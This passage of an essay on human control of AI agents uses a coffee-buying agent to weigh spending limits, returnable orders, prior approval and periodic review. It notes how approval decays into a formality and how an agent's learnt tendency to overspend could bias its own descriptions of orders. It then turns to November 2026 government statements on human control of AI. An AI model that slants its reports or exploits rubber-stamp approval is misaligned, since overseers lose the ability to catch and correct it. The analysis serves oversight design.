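| Later review | Yes, because more can go wrong between reviews | Partly, in choosing a remedy | The money may already be gone |

Suppose the bank limits the agent's card to £200 a month. Forty cases of coffee at £60 each would cost £2,400, so the bank would decline the payment whether the agent was pursuing a goal or had misread a page, even if nobody was watching. The limit also makes it easier to trace responsibility, because the manager can accept responsibility for a loss of up to £200 without knowing what might cause it. A budget in the agent's instructions is a weaker safeguard, since it works only if the agent follows it. Agency can still affect what the manager should limit, because a system that aims to spend more may spend on anything the limit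 leaves out. The limit should therefore cover total spending, not just coffee.

**Reversible orders.** The firm could buy only from shops that accept returns within 14 days. If the manager checks the orders every 30 days, the return period will have ended for more than half of them. If the manager checks weekly, any order could still be returned. The safeguard therefore depends on how long the agent runs without human review, but it works equally well whether or not the agent has a goal.

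**Prior approval.** An approval rule reduces the agent's autonomy, but it doesn't always give the manager more control. Suppose again that one order in 5,000 is absurdly large. At 1,000 purchases a year, one will occur about every five years, and by then the manager will have approved about 2,000 sensible requests. Few people would still be reading them carefully. Approval has become a formality if the manager would have approved a bad order too, which is Nozick's test applied to the manager. The record of 400 approvals and no refusals doesn't show whether this has happened, because all 400 orders may have been fine.

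Approval is a formality if the manager lacks the time or information to judge, or has no real option of refusing. Raising the approval threshold from £3 to £50 would leave only a few unusual requests, which the manager might actually read. This would give the agent more autonomy, but it might also give the manager more control. Agency matters if the manager relies on the agent's description of an order, because a learnt tendency to spend more could affect the description as well as the choice. The manager can reduce this problem by checking prices with the shop.

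Reviewing a month's orders together can reveal a pattern that approvals miss. A coffee that costs £2 more than the old one wouldn't look suspicious in a single order, but five orders a month would add £120 a year. The longer the agent runs without people, the more a review has to cover. Agency affects what the manager should do next. If the shop's page layout caused the switch, changing shops may solve the problem, but a tendency the agent has learnt would probably reappear with the next supplier.

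For a system that buys coffee, a spending limit, the option to return goods and a weekly review would probably be enough, with approval only for unusual orders. Wood and Rebera recommend combining different kinds of protection so that they don't share the same gaps. This is harder with weapons, because nobody can reverse an attack. Control then depends more on prior approval, which can easily become a formality when people are rushed or tired.

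### Government statements in November 2026

Several governments called for human control over AI in November 2026 without saying whether control requires understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Taking part is a weaker requirement than control, since an operator who approves every target by reflex also takes part. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it.

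The British statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is more specific. It lists four guardrails that Andy Burnham wants other countries to agree on, including that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". It also warns that AI might improve itself in ways that "we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control". The statement mentions both understanding and control but doesn't say that one depends on the other. The transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* doesn't say this either. In the transcript, Burnham calls for "control at every level" and quotes a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which warns that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

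Taken literally, the British guardrail doesn't require insight into a system's workings. The manager can tell from a bank statement that something has gone wrong and cancel the card. But this works only when people can recognise a bad result, such as forty cases of coffee. Burnham was most concerned about AI that builds its own successors. People may be unable to tell from a successor's behaviour alone whether something has gone wrong, so they may need to understand at least some of its workings to keep control.
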